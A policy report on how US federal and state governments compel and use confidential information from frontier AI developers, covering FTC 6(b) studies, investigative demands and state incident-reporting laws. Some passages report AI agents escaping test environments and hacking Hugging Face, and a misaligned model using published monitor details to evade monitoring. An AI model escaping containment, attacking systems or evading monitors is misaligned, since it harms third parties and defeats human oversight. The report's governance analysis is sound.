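# How governments can compel and use confidential information from frontier AI developers

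## What regulators need to know and how they can demand it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Legislators often define them by the computing power they use for training, with 10^26 operations as a common threshold, and sometimes also by revenue. Governments that want to oversee these companies need facts about models, tests, accidents and security that the companies hold and outsiders mostly cannot see. An agency can order a company to answer questions, require regular reports, test a model itself or keep officials in continuous contact with the firm. Regulators have long used these methods in other industries, and by the end of 2025 California, New York and the European Union had written some of them into AI law. Once officials have the information, they still have to understand it, keep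 it secret and act on it.

### Why government starts behind

Outsiders can learn about a public model without its developer's cooperation, because customers complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that none of this happens with internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Yet internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let a model write experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer could do. From outside, officials cannot reliably tell which of these systems exist, what they can do or what has gone wrong with them. By contrast, US nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies send trial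 protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

An agency also normally has to establish that a company falls under its authority before it can compel answers, but an AI developer itself holds the facts that would settle this (training compute, capabilities, uses). Kwon and Casper argue that a developer could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of a reporting duty, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, goes further, arguing that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

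Voluntary publication has not given regulators the information they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2024 index of developers' openness, in which companies scored an average of 31% for what they disclosed about reducing risks and 15% for what they disclosed about the effects of their models in use. Those scores are old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found that policymakers had limited access to information on how developers test for and monitor emerging risks.

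### Five kinds of information, and what disclosure costs

The information a regulator might want from a developer falls roughly into five categories: capabilities and test results, internal deployment, incidents, security practices, and business facts such as computing power and contracts. Disclosing some of these could do much more harm than disclosing others.

Capabilities and test results show officials what a model can do. They include benchmark scores, findings from red-teaming (testers attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) and evidence of dangerous skills. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives sample lists of what developers would report. For biology, a developer would report whether its model can explain how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen, and how testers found out. If such a report leaked, it could help an attacker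 and so harm the public as well as the developer. Developers also worry that rivals will learn of a new model long before its release. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to hand over test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

For internal deployment, the useful facts are the tasks a company gives its models, how long they work without human steering, who has access, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that such details could expose proprietary workflows and give competitors ideas. They add that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might feel compelled to speed up their own. The facts also become outdated quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its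 developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, although no single change looked large enough to report.

Incidents are events in which something went wrong, and Kolt and colleagues would include near misses. Disclosing an incident exposes the firm to bad publicity and lawsuits. It can also endanger others, because many models share the same weaknesses and attackers may exploit a published flaw in other models before anyone fixes it. Deciding which events count as incidents has been the harder problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen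 the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026).

Security practices cover how a developer protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), screens staff and monitors its own AI systems. Careless disclosure could do the most direct damage here, because a description of the defences would also help thieves get past them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, might use the description to evade monitoring. They say a company can usually safely publish its general methods of shaping a model's behaviour, but not the details of particular monitors.

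Business facts cover chips, data centres, cloud contracts, spending and ownership. Disclosing them mostly threatens commercial interests, since a supplier or rival could use contract terms in bargaining. These facts help officials work out which companies cross a compute threshold. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give details of hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations only to government.

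### Public and confidential disclosure

Many of these drawbacks depend on who reads the answer. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm and agencies have few staff. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make the accusation because the commitment was public. If OpenAI had owed the assessments only to a state office, outsiders would not have known whether it had submitted them.

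A firm may tell a regulator more when the answer will not be published. If it admits in confidence that its internal monitoring is weak, an official can press for repairs without customers, rivals, litigants and attackers learning of the weakness. Charnock and colleagues expect confidential reviews to be more open for this reason, and they warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining itself closely. Aviation has long worked on this principle. NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

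Confidentiality alone does not remove every reason a company has to withhold information. The regulator may still object to what it reads, and the company may still be sued. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest legal safe harbours for companies that report in good faith. Companies may also have few written records to hand over. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers' emails, since an opposing lawyer can use a written note of a danger in court. A right to see documents is therefore more useful when the law also requires companies to create them.

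A law can require both public and confidential disclosure. Casper and colleagues propose redacted documents for the public and complete ones for the authorities. Kolt and colleagues would also divide access within government, so that a report on biological risks goes to specialists in that field and not to every participating agency. The drawback of confidential disclosure is that outsiders cannot check how well officials read what they receive.

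### The legal tools

In a one-off study, an agency sends the same questions to a group of companies to understand their industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, does this through 6(b) orders, which companies must answer even if they are not suspected of wrongdoing. Officials can compare the answers across firms, but the answers cover a single period, and frontier models may have changed by the time staff finish reading them.

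An investigative demand, such as a subpoena or an FTC civil investigative demand, seeks documents, written answers or testimony about a possible breach of the law. Officials can use it to obtain detailed internal records from a company, but they usually need some sign of trouble first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. At the start of October he served OpenAI with a subpoena about the security and risks of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The investigation moved quickly for a state, but it began only after the damage had been done.

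Developers submit standing reports on a schedule or after a defined event, without a new request from regulators. The simplest form is registration, which New York's RAISE Act requires of large frontier developers. Officials can use it to identify the companies to question, but not the systems to ask about. The weakness of most standing reports is that the company writes them. California and New York both require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking a summary against the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the safety frameworks they must publish leave a written record that could later embarrass them. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on someone eventually learning the truth.

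Officials with a right to test or inspect can check a company's description for themselves, as drug inspectors do when they enter factories. A US federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights. An agency needs skilled staff to analyze such material. It also has to know which system to ask for, and Kwon and Casper note that this kind of power can go unused when a company keeps a model internal.

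Continuous supervision gives officials lasting rights to information and discretion over how to respond. It grew out of the oversight of banks, whose supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and demand changes. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, follow up on anything that worried them and, in serious cases, delay a release. Wills concedes that they might use this discretion arbitrarily or extend it to less serious risks, and that their files would attract hackers.

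### Four tests for any tool

Having a power on the statute book says little about whether it works. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government body needs before it receives sensitive reports: information security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. Recast as questions about results, they become four tests:

- Did the tool give regulators an accurate picture in time?
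- Did they act on it?
- Did the material stay secret?
- Did the regulator stay independent of the firms that supplied it?

A company can answer every question and still give regulators an inaccurate picture. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI developers with financial firms, which tend to game regulators' stress tests, and suggests that developers may have considerable room to shape what they share. Information can also arrive too late. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but Bommasani and colleagues recount that this evidence became public only through litigation, which was settled in 1998.

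The tests also conflict with one another. Officials who spend every week with a developer will probably understand it better, but they are more exposed to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to share the interests or outlook of the industry it oversees. Sending a report to more agencies increases the chance that one of them will act, but also the risk of a leak.

### Visibility before strict rules

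Since at least 2024, some researchers have argued that governments should learn more about frontier AI before writing detailed rules for it. Kolt and colleagues argued that policymakers cannot choose sensible aims for regulating a technology if they cannot see how developers build and use it. They pointed to early drafts of the EU AI Act, which omitted general-purpose models. When they wrote, an executive order from President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order, but their argument did not depend on it.

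Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. In the resulting California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers contribute their expertise and independent parties check their claims. The report favours policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

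Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register a model or document its risks. They argue that ignorance about AI may justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule produces the missing knowledge and a badly drawn threshold creates only a little extra paperwork for some company. They list fifteen process measures and count, as of February 2025, nine fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States.

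One difficulty is that governments have not decided what they want to require of AI companies. *An Economy of AI Agents* observes that a tax office or a drug regulator may see confidential records because the law has already settled what firms must do, and the right to information follows from that duty. Companies may also fear that reporting is the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that it could be, but say that evidence should inform lawmakers' decisions and that heavier regulation would follow only if the evidence persuaded them.

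A more damaging objection is that collecting information can become a substitute for acting on it, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they criticise a 2024 appeal for evidence-based AI policy for setting milestones so vague that they could not be missed. The appeal's first author, Rishi Bommasani, was later a lead writer of the California report. To address the problem, that report proposes publishing as much as possible, so that others can press for change, and planning in advance how officials will use what they collect. Publication does little for material that has to stay confidential, so ensuring that officials act on such material depends mostly on the plan.

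The history of tobacco regulation suggests that giving regulators information is not enough. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first regulation required only one line on each packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the companies fought off stronger warnings. Wills would give supervisors the authority to intervene along with the right to know, so that they could act on a worrying discovery without waiting for a new law.

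## One-off compulsory studies by the US Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC make a company file special reports, or answer specific questions in writing, about its business, conduct, practices and management. The agency has used this power for decades, including twice since January 2024 on companies that build AI. The first study led to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the deals that finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The second, on chatbots that act as companions, was still unfinished in June 2026. Such studies have revealed internal documents that companies would not have published themselves, but usually more than a year after the FTC issued its orders.

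### From vote to report

The commissioners first vote on a resolution that names the subject of the study and authorises staff to demand information about it. They then send orders to particular companies. In September 2025 they voted 3–0 to question seven companies about companion chatbots: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC mainly wanted to know how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers and what they do to prevent it.

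The questions can be detailed. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each chatbot company to provide monthly revenue and user numbers by age group since January 2022, and yearly lists of its 100 most popular characters. Each company also had to explain how it had trained and red-teamed its models, which safeguards it had considered before release, why it had rejected any of them, and what qualifications the people doing this work had. Some questions covered products still in development. The FTC could ask a frontier developer similar questions about dangerous capabilities or internal deployment.

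A company normally has 45 days to respond. Within the first 14, it must tell FTC staff which questions it cannot fully answer and who holds the missing information. Tabor (2025), the FTC's secretary, also asked each chatbot company for a telephone call within about two weeks to discuss timing and format. A company can petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a guide to the study by the law firm DLA Piper. The 45-day limit is therefore open to negotiation. In the AI partnerships study, the FTC set the same limit in January 2024, and the companies were still supplying information in September.

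A company official must swear to the answers and explain any gaps in them. If the company does not answer at all, the FTC can send a notice of default, and 30 days later the company starts to owe a daily penalty. In 2025 the penalty was just under $700 a day, or about $250,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The FTC can also ask a federal court to order compliance, which is a more serious threat, though companies can contest the request. Even so, in July 2024 the FTC complained that several pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription drug plans for insurers and employers, had still not finished answering orders from 2022.

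Staff then analyse the material and draft a report, and the commissioners vote on whether to release it. DLA Piper notes that this often takes years. A report can recommend new laws or better conduct, but it is not binding. To change what a company does, the FTC has to bring a case, write a rule, or persuade lawmakers to act.

### Why studies stop at nine companies

Many 6(b) studies cover nine companies or fewer because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the plan to OMB and opens another 30 days of comment. FTC commissioners can overrule an OMB refusal by majority vote, but they cannot skip this process.

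The FTC went through this process to study patent assertion entities, firms that buy patents and make money by demanding payment from alleged infringers. It announced its plan in September 2013 and received clearance in August 2014, so it had to wait eleven months before it could send any orders. During that time, the main patent reform bill passed the House of Representatives and stalled in the Senate.

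Nine orders would probably cover the leading frontier developers, but the limit would matter more if the FTC also wanted answers from cloud providers, chip makers and outside testers. The FTC can also have reasons besides clearance to keep the list short. PYMNTS's *FTC to Question Tech Companies About Risks Around AI-Powered Chatbots*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the agency planned to ask about the nine largest consumer chatbots, and it then chose seven companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he had picked them "very selectively" because he did not want the study to last forever.

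### What the FTC may publish or share

Section 6(f) of the Act allows the FTC to publish what it learns when doing so would serve the public interest, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Section 21(d) applies a similar limit to the results of a study. In practice, staff combine the companies' answers or remove company names.

The FTC may disagree with a company about whether a document is confidential. It promised the companies in the AI partnerships study ten days' notice before disclosing anything they had marked as confidential (Tabor, 2024), and it promised the chatbot companies the same. Section 21 lets a company use that time to ask a federal court to stop the disclosure.

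The Act is less strict about sharing within government. The FTC can pass confidential material to federal and state law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will keep it secret and use it only for law enforcement. Congressional committees can also obtain it. A state attorney general investigating an AI developer might therefore benefit from an earlier federal study. It is less clear that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, could get the material, because it does not enforce any law.

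### How long the studies took

The table below gives the period from the orders to the first published findings. For the patent study, the period starts at the clearance in August 2014.

| Study | Companies | Start | First findings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | 9 | December 2012 | May 2014 | 17 |
| Patent assertion entities | 22, plus some manufacturers | August 2014 | October 2016 | 26 |
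| Unreported technology acquisitions | 5 | February 2020 | September 2021 | 19 |
| Social media and video streaming | 9 | December 2020 | September 2024 | 45 |
| Pharmacy benefit managers | 6 | June 2022 | July 2024 (interim) | 25 |
| AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |
| Surveillance pricing | 8 | July 2024 | January 2025 (initial) | 6 |
| Companion chatbots | 7 | September 2025 | Expected in 2027 | 16 to 27 |

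The median time to published findings is 19 months for the seven studies that have them. This probably understates how long a full study takes, since two of the seven had produced only interim or initial findings by then. Ferguson told MLex that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, which is longer than any in the table.

AI developers release models much faster than the FTC completes these studies. During the twelve months of the partnerships study, Google released Gemini 1.5, OpenAI released GPT-4o and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Answers about the companies' best models would have been out of date by publication. Business arrangements tend to last longer, but they also change. The social media report described practices mainly from 2019 and 2020. By the time it came out, Facebook's parent company had become Meta, and Twitter had been sold and renamed X.

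### What followed from the earlier studies

The nine data brokers held information on nearly every American consumer, mostly without the consumers' knowledge. The FTC asked Congress for a law that would let people see their data and opt out of its sale. Congress did not pass one, but Vermont made data brokers register in 2018, and California followed in 2019.

The patent study distinguished firms that license large portfolios from firms that mostly sue. The second group brought 96% of the lawsuits in the study but earned only about 20% of the revenue. Its licences typically yielded less than $300,000, below the likely cost of defending a case. The FTC recommended changes to the way courts handle such lawsuits, but by then Congress had largely stopped pursuing the reform bills that had prompted much of the interest in the subject.

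For the acquisitions study, the FTC asked Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft about purchases between 2010 and 2019 that merger law had not required them to report. It counted 616. More than three quarters included clauses to stop founders and key employees from competing with the buyer. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when the report came out, said the results showed a need to examine the reporting requirements closely. The study gave officials their first systematic view of these purchases, but most of the deals were years old by then.

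In the social media study, staff found that companies collected vast amounts of personal data, could keep some of it indefinitely and did too little to protect children. Staff called for a federal privacy law, which Congress had not passed when the AI partnerships report appeared four months later. The FTC tightened its children's privacy rule in January 2025, but it had begun that revision in 2019, before the study. Discord, one of the nine companies, complained that the report grouped very different business models together. This is partly unavoidable because the law requires staff to combine the companies' answers, which makes it hard for one company to show that it behaves better than the rest.

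The pharmacy study had the clearest consequences. In July 2024, FTC staff reported that the three largest pharmacy benefit managers handled nearly 80% of US prescriptions and could use that position to put pressure on independent pharmacies. About ten weeks later, the FTC sued all three for allegedly inflating insulin prices. A second interim report, in January 2025, estimated that the three companies' own pharmacies had earned $7.3 billion above the cost of certain specialist generic drugs over about six years. One of the three, Express Scripts, settled the lawsuit in February 2026.

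The benefit manager Express Scripts sued the FTC in September 2024 to make it withdraw the first report, calling it biased and defamatory. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had also dissented from publishing the report in 2024, objecting that it did not give the agency a better understanding of how benefit managers affect consumers. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) cited it as an example of "misguided" 6(b) analysis whose publication she had opposed.

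The surveillance pricing study examined companies that help sellers set different prices for different customers. The FTC published initial findings in January 2025, less than six months after sending the orders and three days before the change of administration. It found that these companies could use details such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Ferguson and Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented because they thought the agency had rushed out the findings before staff had finished the work. Later that year, New York passed a law requiring sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

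It is hard to say how much of this the studies caused. States had their own reasons to regulate data brokers and pricing algorithms, and the FTC could have sued the benefit managers without publishing a report. But the pharmacy case does show that findings can lead to action quickly when the agency that holds them can also sue.

### The AI partnerships study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's technology office put total investment in these partnerships at more than $20 billion by the time the study ended. Press reports had covered the sums invested but not everything the cloud companies received in return.

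Staff limited themselves to five requests so they could work quickly. They asked for the agreements and the reasons behind them, evidence of each partner's influence over the other, analyses that senior managers had seen of the effect on competition, and documents about exclusive rights and the supply of cloud computing. The fifth request covered anything the companies had given other governments, including foreign ones, about the same subjects. An agency that is late to an issue can use a request like this to obtain what its counterparts abroad have already collected.

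#### What the contracts contained

The FTC found that in at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. It could not release a new model on its own before launching it there, or attract customers to its own service with a substantially better version. At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

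All three partnerships committed the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. Staff called this "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the company that provided it. At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate, and that different teams had negotiated them. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. If the FTC had used a voluntary questionnaire instead of compelling disclosure, it would probably have received only the public explanation.

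In return, the developers received computing power at discounts that were sometimes much larger than the cloud companies advertised. They could also get help from the cloud companies' engineers and sell their models to the cloud companies' business customers. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. FTC staff did not establish whether the partnerships had caused this shortage or whether it had continued.

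The documents also showed how much the cloud companies learned about the developers. Several partnerships gave them access to valuable technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. At least one allowed employees to work inside the partner company, and one respondent described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing infrastructure AI would need. All three cloud companies also build AI models, so they were learning from potential competitors.

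Most of these are business facts. Staff did not ask about dangerous capabilities, safety tests or incidents. Some of the answers still matter for safety. The contract terms would help an official learn who can see a model before its release, or who could press the developer to release it sooner.

#### What readers could not see

The public version seldom shows which company agreed to what. Staff wrote of "at least one partnership" or "one respondent", and blacked out names, percentages and sometimes whole sentences. They disclosed that the partners shared revenue in various ways, but not how. They also disclosed that one cloud company had tried to secure equal treatment on model releases, features and prices, but withheld its name. The size of the discounts is missing too. The published investment totals and spending commitments come from news reports and company announcements.

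Phrases like "at least one" also make it unclear whether a term was common or unusual. Readers cannot tell whether the early release rights, the weekly revenue figures and the use of model outputs all belonged to one unusually close partnership or were spread across three. The FTC's staff acknowledged that confidentiality might limit public analysis of each partnership. The staff could still read the full documents, so this mainly affected Congress, competitors and academics who relied on the published version.

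Removing names may also protect companies less than it appears. When a study covers only three partnerships and two developers, someone who knows the industry could often guess which company a passage describes. The problem would be just as bad in a study of frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Staff could cut more text, but that would make the report less useful.

#### Objections to the report

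In the last days of the Biden administration, all five commissioners had to decide whether to publish the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because the report added valuable insights from company documents. He objected to one section, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect access to computing power and talent, the cost of changing cloud provider, and the flow of sensitive information. He argued that a study that had finished within a year and covered only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak joined his dissent and suggested that a future study might look at whether contracts between AI companies restrict free speech.

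Ferguson's criticism of the evidence had merit. Staff had not collected information from rival cloud companies or other AI developers, and they said that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the report. But Ferguson also accepted that the speed of change in AI may have justified a quick, narrow study. A broader study would have supported firmer conclusions, although the companies might have rewritten their deals before it was finished. One important term changed four days after publication. The report had described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Microsoft then announced that OpenAI could obtain new computing capacity elsewhere, provided that Microsoft had the first chance to supply it.

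Ferguson became chairman that same week. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman's analysis *Cloud and Competition Policy* still described the report's significance as uncertain. The British competition authority had already closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

### The chatbot study

As chairman, Ferguson has faced the same choice between speed and breadth. In June 2026, about eight months after the original deadline, he told MLex that the companies were cooperating and data was already arriving. He said he did not want to publish a report on an industry that had changed since the study began, and he expected to release the report "sometime next year" (2027).

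Ferguson hopes that the findings will help Congress and state legislators, who have mostly had to rely on anecdotes and a few prominent cases. But by June 2026 more than 35 states had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had specific rules on how chatbots deal with minors. The report will arrive too late to shape this first round of legislation, though it may still help legislators revise these laws or help courts judge whether a company knew about a danger.

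He also wanted the study to come before any lawsuits. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He said the companies' answers would show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether the companies' claims were false. His fellow commissioner Mark Meador took a slightly firmer line when the study began. In a statement quoted by DLA Piper, he said the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries showed that a company had broken the law.

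### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC investigated safety incidents at frontier developers without waiting for a study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

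On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), which relies mainly on one unnamed source, reported that the demands were more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The same source said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said that they concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency.

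These demands differ from 6(b) orders in several ways. The FTC can use the answers in a lawsuit. It can question executives in person, whereas a 6(b) order produces written reports and documents. The ten-company rule does not apply, so the agency can add targets without White House clearance. It also has no duty to publish anything, so if it closes the case, the public may never learn what the companies handed over.

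According to DLA Piper, the FTC does not use 6(b) answers for law enforcement, although a study can guide later cases. But studies and investigations are not fully separate. In the chatbot order, the FTC let companies refer to answers they had already given to an earlier investigative demand instead of repeating them. OpenAI has now received both a 6(b) order and an investigative demand, so its lawyers have reason to write every answer to the study with a possible lawsuit in mind. This may make the answers more careful and less informative.

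The FTC's consumer protection powers also limit the investigation, because they cover only unfair and deceptive practices. This helps to explain why staff asked for marketing materials as well as incident records. The powers fit best when a company has misled its customers about safety, but Curi noted that some of the incidents involved unreleased models. Those models have no customers to mislead, and the people they harm may have no dealings with the developer. The FTC could try to argue that weak safeguards were unfair to consumers, but Ferguson told MLex in June that he preferred to apply established legal principles. This would be less of a problem for a 6(b) study, because the agency can ask about a company's practices without first deciding which law they might have broken.

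## Reports that American law requires from frontier developers

The FTC has to decide what to ask before it can send an order, and its studies and investigations eventually end. Under a standing reporting requirement, companies send officials reports without being asked, which matters most for internal events that outsiders would not think to ask about. The federal government began to require such reports from AI developers in 2023 but dropped the requirement within fifteen months. By December 2026, California had a reporting law in force, New York and Illinois had laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and members of Congress had proposed several federal versions.

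### The Defense Production Act reports

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries the country needs for its defence. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security of the model weights and the results of red-team tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

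In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that was above the thresholds. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

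The 1950 Act gave these reports strong legal backing. It allows the government to issue subpoenas, inspect a company's records and take sworn testimony, and anyone who wilfully discloses confidential answers can go to prison. But the duty to report on AI came from the executive order, which any later president could revoke. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made its rule final.

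### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

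An incident report can be very short, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised annual summary.

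Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and later amended, closely follows the California law. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *The Paypers* reported in November 2026 that New York had opened its register of large developers.

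Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as a check on what they write about themselves. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called this requirement a first for any state.

#### What counts as an incident

The deadlines apply only to events that meet narrow definitions. In California, the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

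Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face largely because nobody was killed or injured.

A narrow definition makes compliance easier because companies know what they must report. It also spares an emergency office with few AI specialists from thousands of reports of minor misbehaviour, which it would struggle to sort through. But if officials learn of a stolen model only after it has hurt someone, it is too late to prevent that harm.

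The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI incident reporting with the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Summaries of internal risk are meant to give officials some warning before an incident occurs. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

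These summaries are the only regular account of unreleased models that any American government receives by law. They may be the most valuable filings under SB 53, because companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them. But the law does not prescribe a length, format or method of assessment, so one company could send forty pages of test results and another a single page of general assurances. Kwon and Casper's criticism that officials cannot check a summary against the underlying data applies to both.

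SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But an honest summary can leave out a great deal, because it covers only what the company has assessed. If staff never examined what a test model was doing on the internet, a truthful summary would not include it.

### The jurisdiction problem

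A company's own records contain most of the facts that decide whether a reporting law applies to it. Under SB 53, these facts are the company's training compute and, for most duties, its revenue, which large companies often announce. If a complaint concerns an incident, the official bringing it must also have grounds to believe that the event happened and met the law's definition.

This is not much of an obstacle with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are clearly frontier developers. But even with them, officials may not know that an incident has occurred. California's attorney general would have had little reason to subpoena OpenAI if the Hugging Face attack had stayed secret.

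A well-funded company that sells nothing could train a very powerful model for its own research and never release it. In California, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but without $500 million in revenue it would not have to file the quarterly summaries of internal risk. A company that only uses its models internally may therefore be exempt from a requirement intended for internal models.

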